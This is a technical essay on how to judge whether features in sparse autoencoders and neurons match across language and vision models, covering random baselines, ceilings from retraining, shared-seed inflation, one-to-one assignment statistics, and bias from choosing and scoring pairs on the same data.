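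Wang and colleagues also compared the two models' neurons, whose best matches had an average correlation of 0.291, against a random baseline of 0.078. A correlation of 0.2 is therefore more than twice the average chance level for neurons but about equal to the average chance level for dictionary features. The number of candidates affects the chance level too little to explain much of the difference between the two.

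The ceilings show how high the score could realistically be. When Wang and colleagues trained a second set of SAEs on the same Pythia model, the average best match was 0.806. When they used another Pythia model with a different training seed, it was 0.725. Between Pythia and Mamba, it was 0.681. Of the 0.319 gap between that score and a perfect one, retraining the SAEs accounts for 0.194, retraining the model for another 0.081, and changing the architecture for the remaining 0.044.

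We can calibrate the score as Gröger and colleagues do, but with a measured ceiling instead of a perfect score. With 0.196 as the floor, Mamba's score covers 92% of the distance to the second Pythia model's score and 80% of the distance to the score of the second set of SAEs. These percentages are slightly too low if the random average is below 0.196. They are also ratios of averages, so they don't mean that 92% of Pythia's features exist in Mamba.

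The experiment has no equivalent ceiling for neurons. Wang and colleagues take the low neuron score as evidence that comparing individual neurons across architectures is uninformative. But Gurnee and colleagues found that GPT-2 neurons also match poorly between training runs of the same architecture. Comparing neurons between two Pythia models would show how much of the low score comes from the change of architecture.

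The appendices repeat the comparison in other settings. The last column divides the Pythia–Mamba average by the average for two Pythia models.

| Setting | Pythia and Mamba | Two Pythia models | Two sets of SAEs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 0.681 | 0.725 | 0.806 | 94% |
| Half the sparsity penalty | 0.673 | 0.717 | 0.800 | 94% |
| Twice the sparsity penalty | 0.720 | 0.766 | 0.833 | 94% |
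| Twice the dictionary size | 0.701 | 0.733 | 0.795 | 96% |
| SAEs that keep the $k$ largest activations | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.726 | 95% |
| Computer code as the text | 0.745 | 0.782 | 0.806 | 95% |
| Models with 2.8 billion parameters | 0.792 | 0.847 | 0.878 | 94% |

The raw Pythia–Mamba average varies from 0.643 to 0.792, but the ratio hardly changes. Doubling the sparsity penalty raised the average by 0.039, nearly as much as the 0.044 gap between the scores for Mamba and a second Pythia model. Comparing raw scores across studies with different SAEs could therefore easily lead to wrong conclusions about architecture. The ratios are calculated without subtracting a floor, because Wang and colleagues report a score for the random SAE only in the main experiment.

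The comparison slightly favours Mamba because its 24 layers provide twice as many candidates as a second Pythia model would. Doubling the candidates raises the chance level by less than 3%, a negligible amount here. The extra layers may matter more because they add intermediate stages of processing where a Pythia feature could have a close counterpart.

A ceiling applies only to the dictionary that supplies the rows. When Wang and colleagues searched in the other direction, Mamba's features had an average best match of 0.74 in Pythia, which is above the 0.725 for two Pythia models. They attribute this to Mamba's larger proportion of simple features, which match more easily. The right ceiling for this search would come from a second Mamba model. With a third architecture, RWKV, the average was 0.61 when Pythia supplied the rows and 0.49 when RWKV did. RWKV may have many features that Pythia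 lacks, or its SAEs may be less reproducible. A second set of SAEs for RWKV would help tell which.

### What each random baseline keeps

Baselines that remove learned structure, such as a random SAE with matched sparsity, differ in how much of the real system they preserve.

| Baseline | Keeps | Removes |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | Dimension and number of features | All information about the layer |
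| Directions drawn with the activations' covariance | The layer's preference for some directions | The features learned by the SAE |
| Random SAE with matched sparsity | Real activations and the number of active features | Learned directions and their firing rates |
| SAE with a frozen random part | Training of the remaining weights | Either learned directions or learned detectors |
| SAE trained on noise with the activations' covariance | The full SAE training procedure | Structure beyond the mean and covariance |
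| SAE trained on an untrained model | The text, architecture and SAE training procedure | Everything the model learned |

Random directions are the simplest baseline for decoder cosines, and Liu uses them as the reference for MMCS. This baseline is too low if both dictionaries favour the same few directions. To correct for this, a researcher can draw each vector from a normal distribution with the activations' covariance and scale it to length one. For a dictionary of 73,728 features for Gemma-2-2B, whose layers have 2,304 dimensions, uniformly random directions give an average best match of about 0.09. If the covariance were so uneven that the effective dimension was only 100, the average would be roughly 0.4.

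Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs of this size with some parts held at or near random values. In a frozen-decoder SAE, the decoder vectors stay random and training adjusts only the encoder. In a frozen-encoder SAE, the encoder vectors stay random and training adjusts the thresholds and the decoder. A soft-frozen decoder can change, but each vector must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

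Their scores measure how useful and interpretable the features are, not how well two dictionaries match. For one common type of SAE, the soft-frozen version scored 0.88 for interpretability and the fully trained one 0.90. Interpretability here is how accurately a language model predicts, from a feature's description, whether a text will activate the feature, so guessing gives 0.5. On a test of editing facts in the model, the soft-frozen version scored 0.73 and the trained one 0.72. On predicting concepts from single features, the best version with a frozen decoder scored 0.69, compared with 0.72 for full training.

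Full training still has some advantage. Across the layers and models that Korznikov and colleagues tested, fully trained SAEs were significantly better at predicting concepts in 21 of 30 comparisons and at editing facts in 20 of 30. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features had an interpretability score above 0.7. But the small gaps weaken a common argument for matches, that both features in a pair have sensible descriptions, because features near random directions often have them too.

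Korznikov and colleagues also ran one experiment that involves matching. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, trained SAEs with 3,200 features, and searched each SAE for the best match to each known direction. The best match expected by chance has a similarity of about 0.35. When some directions were much more frequent than others, three of the four types of SAE recovered only 7–9% of the directions, almost all among the most frequent. The fourth type recovered 43%. Two SAEs could therefore agree well on the frequent features while both missed most of the rest, and readers could not tell this from their match rate.

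Li (2026) also used frozen and noise-trained SAEs as controls in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*. Li trained SAEs on the image encoders DINOv2 and SigLIP and paired their features by decoder cosine. Li then removed one feature from the encoder's activations, separately removed its match, and compared the effects on the encoder's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two effects was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first. Between trained SAEs, 12% to 70% of pairs passed, depending on the encoder, layer and dictionary size. No pair passed when the second SAE had a frozen random decoder.

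The frozen SAEs also differed from the trained ones in sparsity, which makes that 0% harder to interpret. In SigLIP they had 929 active features per token, compared with 223 in the trained SAEs. SAEs trained on normally distributed noise with the activations' covariance are a closer control. In SigLIP these left 10.6% of the variance unexplained, compared with 9.6% for the trained SAEs and 14.0% for the frozen ones. Li says passes were rare in the controls, so the trained SAEs' results probably depend on more than the covariance of the activations.

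None of these baselines separates what the model learned from what was already in the text. To separate them, a researcher can train SAEs on a model with random weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports broadly similar SAE quality for trained and untrained transformers, across model sizes and layers. This is possible partly because even an untrained transformer gives each token its own random vector, so an SAE can learn a feature for commas even though the model has learned nothing about them.

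SAEs for two different untrained models could match almost perfectly on single-token features, such as a feature for commas, because both models receive the same tokens. The average best match between these SAEs would be a suitable chance level for the claim that two models learned the same features. It would be particularly useful in the Pythia–Mamba comparison, where Wang and colleagues found that the closest matches were mostly single-token features. A random SAE baseline doesn't account for these matches, because a random SAE rarely has a feature for one token.

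Comparing a trained model with an untrained one would be a weaker control than comparing two untrained models, because untrained networks in the study of 162 vision models resembled one another much more than they resembled trained ones. Even a comparison of two untrained models could mislead if their SAEs learn an unusually high proportion of single-token features. The floor would then be too high for a trained dictionary with many abstract features, so separate floors for single-token features and others would be safer.

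### Matches from shared starting weights

Two dictionaries can also match because they started out the same, which can happen with archetypal SAEs. Ordinary SAEs of the same size usually have identical starting weights too if they share a random seed. Training changes the decoder vectors, but perhaps not enough to remove the similarity.

Suppose that a feature in one SAE ends with a cosine of $c$ to its starting direction, and the feature with the same starting direction in the other SAE ends with a cosine of $c'$. The cosine between the two trained vectors is then

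$$\cos(\mathbf{d},\mathbf{d}') = c\,c' + \sqrt{1-c^2}\,\sqrt{1-c'^2}\,\cos\phi$$

where $\phi$ is the angle between the directions in which training moved them. If those movements are unrelated, $\cos\phi$ is close to 0 in a wide layer, and the result is about $c\,c'$. Two features that each kept a cosine of 0.8 with a shared start would therefore have a cosine of 0.64, even if they had learned nothing in common.

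Such small movements occur, at least early in training. Korznikov and colleagues followed an SAE for Gemma-2-2B and found its decoder vectors still close to their starting directions after 5% of training, when it explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end. After 10% of training, the cosines with the starting directions were concentrated near 0.8. The cosine measurements stop there, so they don't show how much of the similarity remains in a finished SAE.

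Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, one of the most widely used public collections of SAEs, covers the layers of the Gemma 2 language models. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the collection started from the same random seed. The collection's technical report, *Gemma Scope* (2024), lists matching features across adjacent layers as an open problem, and *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) matched them using only the SAEs' weights. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the positive matching results probably depend on the shared seed.

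Some of the matches may still be real. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running hidden state, so neighbouring layers share coordinates and have similar activations, and some features should persist from one layer to the next. But because the SAEs share a seed, a high decoder cosine could reflect either persistence or their common starting point. To measure persistence, a researcher would need to compare SAEs trained on neighbouring layers from different seeds. Two SAEs trained on the same layer from different seeds would provide the ceiling for that comparison.

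Counting the features that match the feature with the same index in the other dictionary tests whether a shared initialization influences the result. If two SAEs are initialized independently, a feature's index is arbitrary, so each of $p$ features has a probability of $1/p$ of matching the feature with the same index. The expected number of such matches is therefore 1, whatever the size of the dictionary. Hundreds of same-index matches would show that the shared initialization still influences the result.

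Starting two SAEs from the same directions can inflate their decoder cosines, but it affects activation correlation between different models much less. Each model has its own coordinates, so the same starting direction detects different things in each model from the outset. If a pair of models has high decoder cosines but low activation correlations, shared starting directions are a possible cause.

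### High decoder cosines between rotated models

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compares nine training runs of Pythia-70m, whose hidden state has 512 dimensions, using SAEs trained separately on each run. In the intermediate layers, at least 99% of features had a match in another run with a decoder cosine above 0.5, and the average best match was 0.91 to 0.93. For dictionaries with eight times as many features as dimensions, the average best match expected by chance is about 0.16.

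But in most layers, an SAE from one run reconstructed another run's activations worse than a constant equal to their average would. McCann also correlated each feature's activations in one run with its activations when the SAE was applied to another run. The average correlation was between 0.01 and 0.08, depending on the layer.

McCann then found the rotation that best aligned the two runs' activations. After this rotation, the SAE explained 85% to 99% of the variance. The rotation looked random. Its distance from the identity matrix averaged 31.99, compared with an expected 32.00 for a random rotation, and its eigenvalues also followed the distribution for random rotations. These tests alone can't establish randomness, because shifting every coordinate by one place would pass both, but McCann separately ruled out a simple reordering of the coordinates.

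The recovery after rotation is weaker evidence of shared features than it appears. In a toy model that McCann studied in more detail, SAEs had an explained variance of 0.976 to 0.990 on the rotated activations of other runs. The same type of SAE scored 0.94 to 0.98 on random noise with the right mean and covariance, so most of the recovery could come from aligning the covariances. In the Pythia runs, the correlations between features rose to 0.25–0.44 after rotation, but random features would also correlate better once the activations were aligned. Testing a random SAE on the same rotated activations would show how much of the increase is specific to learned features.

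The high decoder cosines are harder to explain. McCann concludes that the decoders align while the encoder reads from a rotated space. But each decoder has to reconstruct its own model's activations, so it should rotate too. Even if two models had exactly the same features, a random rotation between their spaces would make a feature's direction in one model unrelated to its direction in the other, and the average best match would be about 0.16. Shared learned features therefore can't explain a cosine of 0.91 if the rotation is as random as it seems.

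A shared starting seed would explain the numbers. Two features that each kept a cosine of 0.96 with a common starting direction would have a cosine of about 0.92 with each other, by the formula above. McCann extracted only 65,536 tokens to train and evaluate each SAE, or 16 per feature, compared with the 8 billion that Paulo and Belrose used. With so little data, the vectors may have stayed near their starting directions, unless training reused the same tokens many times.

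This remains a hypothesis. McCann does not say in the paper or the accompanying post, *Features of SAEs are universal*, whether the SAEs shared a starting seed, but the code is public, so others can check. If they shared a seed, retraining them with different ones should lower the average decoder cosine towards 0.16. Another test is to apply the fitted rotation to one of the existing dictionaries. This should raise its cosines with the other dictionary if the models share features, and lower them towards chance if the similarity comes from the starting weights.

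## Does requiring one-to-one pairs remove the inflation?

Requiring one-to-one pairs removes very little of the inflation that comes from searching. A one-to-one assignment is still the best of an enormous number of possible pairings, so unrelated units score almost as highly as when each is matched to its most similar partner. The requirement has a larger effect when networks contain duplicate units, split features or different numbers of units, because it stops a study from counting the same partner repeatedly.

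### Four pairing rules on one matrix

Suppose network A has three units and network B has two, with these similarities:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Many-to-one matching gives every unit in A its best match in B. A1 and A2 are both matched to B1, A3 is matched to B2, and the average similarity is 0.67. If each unit in B is matched to its best unit in A instead, B1 and B2 are both matched to A1, and the average is 0.75.

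Mutual best match keeps a pair only if each unit is the other's best match. Only A1 and B1 qualify here. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) used this filter to pair units of image-generating networks with units of image-recognizing ones.

One-to-one assignment uses each unit at most once and maximizes the total similarity. Pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives the highest possible total, 1.4. Pairing A1 with B1 would give at most 1.2, because B2's similarity to the remaining A units is 0.3 or less. The assignment therefore does not match the most similar pair in the matrix, A1 and B1, and leaves A3 without a partner.

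Soft matching, the basis of Khosla and Williams's distance, lets a unit divide its weight among several partners. Each network has a total weight of 1, split equally among its units, so each unit in A has 1/3 and each unit in B has 1/2. The best solution pairs A2 with B1 and A3 with B2, and splits A1's weight evenly between B1 and B2. The weighted average is 0.62. If the networks have equal numbers of units, soft matching gives the same score as one-to-one assignment.

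With a threshold of 0.7, many-to-one matching counts both A1 and A2 as shared. Of the other two hard rules, mutual best match counts only A1 and one-to-one assignment counts only A2.

### An assignment is also a maximum

Two networks with $n$ units each allow $n!$ one-to-one pairings, and the Hungarian algorithm returns the one with the highest total similarity. To model unrelated networks, suppose all the similarities are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The total for any one pairing then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt n$. The expected maximum of $n!$ such totals is at most $\sqrt{n}\sqrt{2\ln n!}$, however much the pairings overlap. Since $\ln n!$ is roughly $n\ln n$, the expected average similarity per pair is at most about $\sqrt{2\ln n}$.

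Lifshits and Tadevosian (2021), in *Gaussian Assignment Process*, proved that the average really does grow at this rate:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\text{average similarity in the best assignment}\big]}{\sqrt{2\ln n}} \to 1 \quad\text{as } n\to\infty$$

Their proof uses a greedy procedure that goes through the rows in order and gives each unit the best partner still available. The first unit has $n$ candidates and the last has only one, but the unit halfway down the list still has $n/2$, and $\sqrt{2\ln (n/2)}$ is only slightly less than $\sqrt{2\ln n}$. Mordant and Segers (2020), in *Maxima and near-maxima of a Gaussian random assignment field*, used the same procedure to prove an equivalent limit.

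The similarity of an unrestricted best match also grows like $\sqrt{2\ln n}$, so in the limit the one-to-one rule removes none of the inflation. For networks of realistic size, the chance level for the best one-to-one assignment lies between the average similarity under greedy assignment and the average under unrestricted matching. The best assignment scores at least as high as the greedy one, and no unit's assigned partner can be more similar than its best match. The table gives both averages in standard deviations, calculated from the expected maxima of independent normal variables.

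| Units in each network | Greedy one-to-one pairing | Unrestricted best match | $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.07 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 2.11 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 2.93 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| 32,768 | 3.89 | 4.13 | 4.56 |

One-to-one assignment lowers the chance level by at most 10% with 1,000 units in each network, and by at most 6% with 32,768. In the earlier example of 1,000 unrelated candidates recorded on 101 images, the average best match was 0.32. If the other network also had 1,000 units, the one-to-one average would be between 0.29 and 0.32.

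*PhysSAE* gives a finite example, using SAEs with 512 features in 128 dimensions. The Hungarian algorithm pairs two random dictionaries of that size at an average cosine of 0.255. The formula $F(t)^p$ gives 0.266 for unrestricted best matches, so the one-to-one rule lowered the chance level by only 4% in this case.

Trained dictionaries from different seeds reached 0.265 to 0.270, which is 0.010 to 0.015 above the 0.255 chance level from the same procedure. Compared with the unrestricted chance level of 0.266, they would show no clear agreement. The excess over 0.255 is larger than sampling variation in an average of 512 pairs would explain, but far too small to show that the dictionaries share many directions. It could also come from a slight common preference for the layer's busiest directions.

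The null distribution therefore has to include the assignment step, as in the study of 162 vision models, which repeated the assignment after every shuffle. The table for the normal distribution can't replace this null distribution when activations are sparse. *On the maximum of random assignment process* (2022) gives the growth rates for other distributions. If the similarities have exponential tails, the average assigned entry grows like $\ln n$ instead of $\sqrt{2\ln n}$. For 1,000 units, these leading terms are 6.9 and 3.7, respectively.

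Repeating the assignment for every shuffle can take a lot of computation. EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose work, reported that a standard implementation of the Hungarian algorithm took eight hours and over 300 gigabytes of memory for dictionaries of about 131,000 features. At that size, two hundred shuffles would take more than two months on one machine. For any matrix, the optimal assignment's average lies between the greedy average and the average best match, so a researcher can compute those two after each shuffle instead. The average best match is the cautious choice of null because it can only set the chance level too high.

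The one-to-one rule lowers the chance level even less when one network is much larger than the other. Suppose 1,000 units are matched one-to-one with units from a set of 8,000. The last unit in the greedy procedure still has 7,001 candidates, so the chance level lies between 3.78 and 3.80 standard deviations, compared with 3.80 for unrestricted matching. *On the Properties of the Maximum of a Random Assignment Process* (2025) proves a law of large numbers for the maximum total in rectangular matrices like this one, so for large dictionaries a single simulated assignment is close to the expected value.

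### Luck under mutual best match and strict thresholds

Mutual best match sounds strict, but it accepts many pairs of unrelated units. In a matrix of independent random similarities, an entry is a mutual best match if it is the largest of the $2n-1$ entries in its row and column. This happens with a probability of $1/(2n-1)$, and there are $n^2$ entries, so the expected number of mutual pairs is

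$$\frac{n^2}{2n-1} \approx \frac n2$$

About half of all units would therefore still have a mutual best match by luck under the one-to-one rule. These matches are also more similar on average than ordinary best matches, because each is the largest of nearly twice as many similarities. With 1,000 units per network, they average 3.4 standard deviations, compared with 3.2 for ordinary best matches.

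Real networks can produce far fewer mutual pairs by chance than a matrix of independent random similarities would. If the units within each network resemble one another, a few units may be the best match for most of the other network, and each of them can be in only one mutual pair. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* counts mutual best matches in language models with about 40,000 to 2 million neurons. The same procedure found few matches in untrained networks, and their number did not grow consistently with model size. In trained models, the number of matches grew roughly as the 0.5th to 0.7th power of the number of neurons, whereas in an independent random matrix it would grow in direct proportion. The count in trained models could not have shown on its own whether the matches exceeded chance, because chance alone can match anywhere from almost none to half of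 the units.

With a strict threshold, the choice of matching rule hardly affects the number of lucky matches. Suppose two networks have 1,000 units each, and an unrelated pair has a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing the threshold. About ten of the million pairs will pass by luck. Usually no two of them will share a unit, so many-to-one matching, mutual best match and one-to-one assignment will all accept nearly all of them. Reducing their number would require a higher threshold or less noise.

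An assignment also pairs unrelated units almost arbitrarily. Mordant and Segers point out that a large random matrix usually has many assignments that have nearly the highest total but differ in most of their pairs. A small change in the similarities can then replace most of the pairs while hardly affecting the average. This is a reason to distrust examples of weakly matched pairs, even if the average score is stable.

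### One-to-one pairing in vision networks

Li and colleagues introduced the comparison between many-to-one and one-to-one pairing in their study of four image-recognition networks. They called the many-to-one version a semi-matching. Its total similarity is never lower than the one-to-one total, because it maximizes the same sum without requiring that each unit be matched only once.

For most units in the first convolutional layer, especially the best-matched ones, best-match and one-to-one pairing gave the same partner. Where they differed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. Li and colleagues suggest that this happens because the networks devote different numbers of units to the same kind of content. If one network has six filters for human faces and another has five, five of the six can be paired with close counterparts, but the sixth is left with an almost unrelated filter.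 Its low score reflects a difference in the number of face filters, even though both networks represent faces.

The share of units with no match above 0.5 was 17% in the first convolutional layer, 37% in the second, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth. These layers have at most 384 candidates, and every unit has activations at many positions in thousands of images, so sampling noise is negligible. However, Li and colleagues did not subtract a baseline for content that all units share. In the first layer, even the worst many-to-one matches had correlations near 0.3. A random-rotation baseline could show whether random mixtures would reach correlations that high.

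### One-to-one pairing in sparse autoencoders

Paulo and Belrose used one-to-one assignment to get their figure of 42% shared features in Pythia-160M. Their SAEs have 32,768 features each, reconstruct the output of the sixth MLP, and were trained on the same text in the same order. For each pair of SAEs, they ran the Hungarian algorithm twice, once to maximize the total cosine between encoder vectors and once to do the same for decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared only if both runs gave it the same partner and it met the 0.7 threshold.

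Features with the same partner in both runs had an average similarity of 0.72, compared with 0.33 for the rest. According to EleutherAI's post, the threshold is 0.7 because that excludes more than 99% of the features whose two partners differ. Each decoder starts training as a copy of its encoder, so the two runs aren't fully independent checks, but the rule is still stricter than a decoder threshold alone.

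Two SAEs with about 131,000 features each, trained on an MLP of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Paulo and Belrose also trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia layer and matched features between all 36 pairs of the nine SAEs. On average, about 35% of an SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added SAEs, and a power law that levels off above zero fitted the decline significantly better than one that falls toward zero. Some features might therefore never recur, though nine SAEs are a small basis for extrapolation.

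Pairing each feature with its highest-cosine match, instead of using the Hungarian algorithm, left the share of common features in these results essentially unchanged. Most features had the same similarity under both rules, and the exceptions were features whose best match already had another partner. Gerasimov and colleagues switched from many-to-one matching to one-to-one assignment for their SAEs on GPT-2, and the features matched under both rules made up 97.8% of those matched under either.

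Geometry explains part of this agreement. If several features in A have decoder vectors at right angles to one another, the squares of their cosines with any one feature in B add up to at most 1. At a threshold of 0.7, at most two such features can share a partner, since $3\times0.7^2 = 1.47$. At 0.5 the limit is four, and at 0.3 it is eleven. The same limit holds for correlations when A's units are uncorrelated with one another. A unit in B can have more close matches than this only if the units that match it resemble one another.

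Even the features with conflicting partners average 0.33, more than twice the 0.15 that the best of 32,768 random directions reaches by chance in 768 dimensions. These features may have partial counterparts, or the features of both dictionaries may be concentrated in the same directions of the layer. In the small language model described earlier, by contrast, the group of low cosines closely matched those of random vectors.

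Other details of a study can matter more than its pairing rule. EleutherAI's post, which preceded the paper, reported that 53% of features were shared, while the paper reported 42% for the same layer, dictionary size and definition. Comparisons between training methods may be less sensitive to such details. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) ranks methods for learning dictionaries on the image model CLIP by agreement between seeds, and the ranking was the same whether the Hungarian algorithm used decoder cosines or activations. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* reports the average best match alongside the share of features with a best match above 0.7 and Paulo and Belrose's stricter share, so readers can see how much the rule matters in each case.

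### When the rule changes the answer

Many-to-one matching and one-to-one assignment differ most when a model has duplicate neurons. If another model had only 60 beginning-of-text neurons to GPT-2 medium's 105, many-to-one matching could find a close partner for all 105, while one-to-one assignment would find one for at most 60. The other 45 would get unrelated partners or none. Many-to-one matching is therefore the wrong test of whether the models have the same number of such neurons, and one-to-one assignment is the wrong test of whether each neuron's function also exists in the other model.

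Popular units raise many-to-one scores in a similar way, especially at low thresholds. A broad feature for computer code in network B might correlate at 0.5 with dozens of related code features in network A. All of them would count as matched, although B has only one feature for the whole topic. Counting the distinct partners in B reveals this without a second matching procedure. If 1,000 matched units in A share 200 partners, a match rate based on A greatly overstates how much of A's set of features B reproduces.

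Feature splitting produces a borderline case at the usual threshold of 0.7. Suppose one SAE has a single broad feature where another has two finer ones, whose decoder vectors are orthogonal, and the broad feature's vector points halfway between them. Its cosine with each is $1/\sqrt2$, or 0.707. Many-to-one matching from the finer SAE counts two shared features, while one-to-one assignment and mutual best match count at most one. If the broad feature instead splits evenly into three orthogonal features, the cosines drop to 0.577 and every rule counts zero, even though the broad feature's vector is a weighted sum of the other three.

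When two dictionaries differ in size, one-to-one assignment must leave some features in the larger one unmatched. In the comparison of Pythia with Mamba, Mamba had twice as many features, so at least half of them would have no partner under a one-to-one rule, however similar the models were. Anyone reporting a one-to-one match rate should therefore state which dictionary is in the denominator.

Ignoring the unpaired units causes the opposite error. Khosla and Williams illustrate it with two three-unit networks, whose similarity to each other is 0, and a third network of six units. Each small network has a perfect similarity of 1 with the large one under many-to-one matching, and also under one-to-one assignment that leaves out the surplus units. These scores could wrongly suggest that the two small networks resemble each other. Soft matching gives 0.5 for each comparison with the large network,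 because half of the large network's weight has to go to dissimilar partners. It also gives the same score in both directions, so it is suitable for comparing whole inventories. It is less suitable for checking whether a particular feature exists elsewhere, because a perfect counterpart in a larger dictionary receives only part of the feature's weight.

No pairing rule can detect a group of units that corresponds to another group only as a whole. Li and colleagues found that they could predict units in the first convolutional layer of one network from an average of 4.7 units in the other, and units in the second layer from 2.5. They concluded that small groups of units often cover the same subspace with different axes. Gerasimov and colleagues similarly concluded that their unstable SAE features occupy similar subspaces in different training runs. But those subspaces are large, with an effective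 rank of 59% to 65% of the layer's dimensions. Two unrelated sets of features could overlap considerably in subspaces that large just by favouring the layer's most active directions, so a claim of shared subspaces needs its own chance level.

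## What goes wrong when pairs are chosen and scored on the same activations?

Whichever pairing rule a researcher uses, the chosen pairs owe part of their similarity to luck. If the researcher scores them on the same activations, the result includes that luck. The mistake of using the same data to select a result and measure it is called circular analysis, or double dipping. The solution is to score each pair on activations that were not used to choose it.

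### Circular analysis in brain imaging

A brain scanner records activity in tens of thousands of small cubes of tissue, called voxels, and researchers often analyse only the voxels that seem to respond to their task. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, showed that this can go badly wrong. They scanned people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They used all the scans to select voxels that responded differently in any two conditions. They split the scans in half only after this selection, then learned the typical activity patterns from one half and used them to identify the kind of object and the kind of judgement in the other.

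Both accuracies were above 90%, compared with 50% for guessing. But when they replaced the scans with random numbers, the accuracies were about as high, because the selection had used both halves of the data, including the test half. After they excluded the test half from the selection, the accuracy for random numbers fell to chance. In the real scans, the accuracy for judgements also fell to chance, while the accuracy for objects fell to about 75%. The finding for objects was therefore real but exaggerated, and the finding for judgements was noise.

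Kriegeskorte and colleagues also checked all 134 functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) studies that five leading journals published in 2008. At least 42% contained a circular analysis, though it did not necessarily affect the main conclusion.

Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, examined a case closer to unit matching. Many studies had reported correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and personality scores. Such correlations are implausible because neither measurement is reliable enough. Even a perfect underlying relation would give an expected correlation of about 0.74. They asked the researchers behind 55 articles how they had calculated their correlations, and 53 replied. For 28 of the articles, the researchers had searched for voxels that correlated with the personality score and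 then reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data.

Vul and colleagues showed what such a search can produce by comparing temperatures at an Alaskan weather station with the prices of 3,315 stocks and other securities over ten trading days. The securities they selected had an average correlation of −0.87 with the temperature.

In *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009), Lieberman, Berkman and Wager replied that searching the whole brain is a valid way to find regions with a reliable correlation. In their *Reply to comments* (2009), Vul and colleagues agreed, provided the search corrects for the number of voxels, but they objected to the reported size of the correlations. They knew of only one reanalysis with independent data, in which a correlation of about 0.81 fell to 0.56, reducing the share of variance explained from 66% to 31%.

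Repeating the search for the best-matching unit inside every shuffle gives a valid test of whether the best match exceeds chance, but it does not correct the match's inflated similarity score. A researcher who wants to know how similar the two units are needs to score them on activations that were not used to choose the pair, even if the match is highly significant.

Averaging only the pairs above a similarity threshold gives a value that is too high, even if the researcher fixed the pairs in advance. *Big Correlations in Little Studies* (Yarkoni, 2009) shows the same effect in simulated tests of a single correlation, with 20 people and a true correlation of 0.3. The tests that passed a strict significance threshold had an average correlation of 0.73, because no correlation below about 0.65 could pass. Yarkoni concluded that small samples were the main cause of the high published correlations.

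Comparisons between scores can be circular too. One study that Vul and colleagues discuss reported that activity in a brain region correlated with jealousy at 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women. But the researchers had chosen the location because of its correlation in men, so the selection could inflate only the men's figure. If a researcher chooses a unit's partner on English text and finds that the pair agrees less on French text, the drop may also be partly due to the selection.

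### How large the bias is

Suppose a unit in network A has one real counterpart in network B, with a true correlation of 0.3, and B also has 1,000 unrelated units. All activations are normally distributed, and the sample has 100 independent tokens. The highest correlation among the unrelated units then averages about 0.32 by chance, so the search picks the real counterpart only about 43% of the time.

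When the real counterpart has the highest correlation, that correlation averages 0.38 instead of 0.3, because it usually needs some upward noise to rank first. When an unrelated unit ranks first, its correlation averages 0.33. The researcher therefore reports 0.35 on average. On fresh tokens, the real counterpart averages 0.3 and an unrelated unit averages 0, so the chosen pairs average only 0.13.

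| Independent tokens | Real counterpart wins | Average score on the search tokens | Average score on fresh tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14% | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 43% | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| 250 | 94% | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The bias almost disappears by 250 tokens because the best unrelated unit then scores only about 0.2. With 50 tokens, the reported score is higher but nearly all of it is due to chance, so a higher score from a smaller sample can be worse evidence of a match.

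The bias shrinks more slowly when many candidates are about equally good, as when a broad feature for computer code has many related features in the other network. If 100 candidates each have a true correlation of 0.3 with the unit and their noise is independent, the highest measured correlation averages 0.51 with 100 tokens, 0.37 with 1,000 and 0.32 with 10,000. Whichever candidate is chosen, its correlation on fresh tokens averages 0.3. In this case the bias is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tokens, so halving it takes about four times as much text.

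These figures are numbers of independent tokens, so the bias can still be large in a long text for features that are rare or stay active throughout a document.

### How to score pairs on fresh text

The following procedure removes this bias.

1. Divide the documents at random into two parts, keeping duplicates and chapters of the same book together.
2. Use the first part for every decision that depends on activations, including which layers to compare, which units to leave out and which partner each unit gets.
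3. Fix the list of pairs and compute their similarities on the second part, without any further search or filtering.
4. Swap the two parts, repeat the whole procedure and average the results.

Splitting by token would treat dependent observations as independent, an error called pseudoreplication. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%.

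Some units will change partners after the swap. The share that keep the same partner is worth reporting because it shows how often noise determined the match.

Splitting the documents in half leaves less text for the search, which makes wrong partners more likely. A researcher can instead divide the documents into ten parts, choose pairs on nine, score them on the tenth, and repeat this for each part. Kriegeskorte and colleagues stress that the selection has to be redone every time.

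A held-out score measures the similarity of the chosen pair, which may not be the best pair. In the example with 100 tokens, the average of 0.13 is a fair estimate for the pairs the search found, but it is below the 0.3 that the unit would have with its real counterpart. A low held-out score can therefore mean either that no counterpart exists or that the search had too little text to find it.

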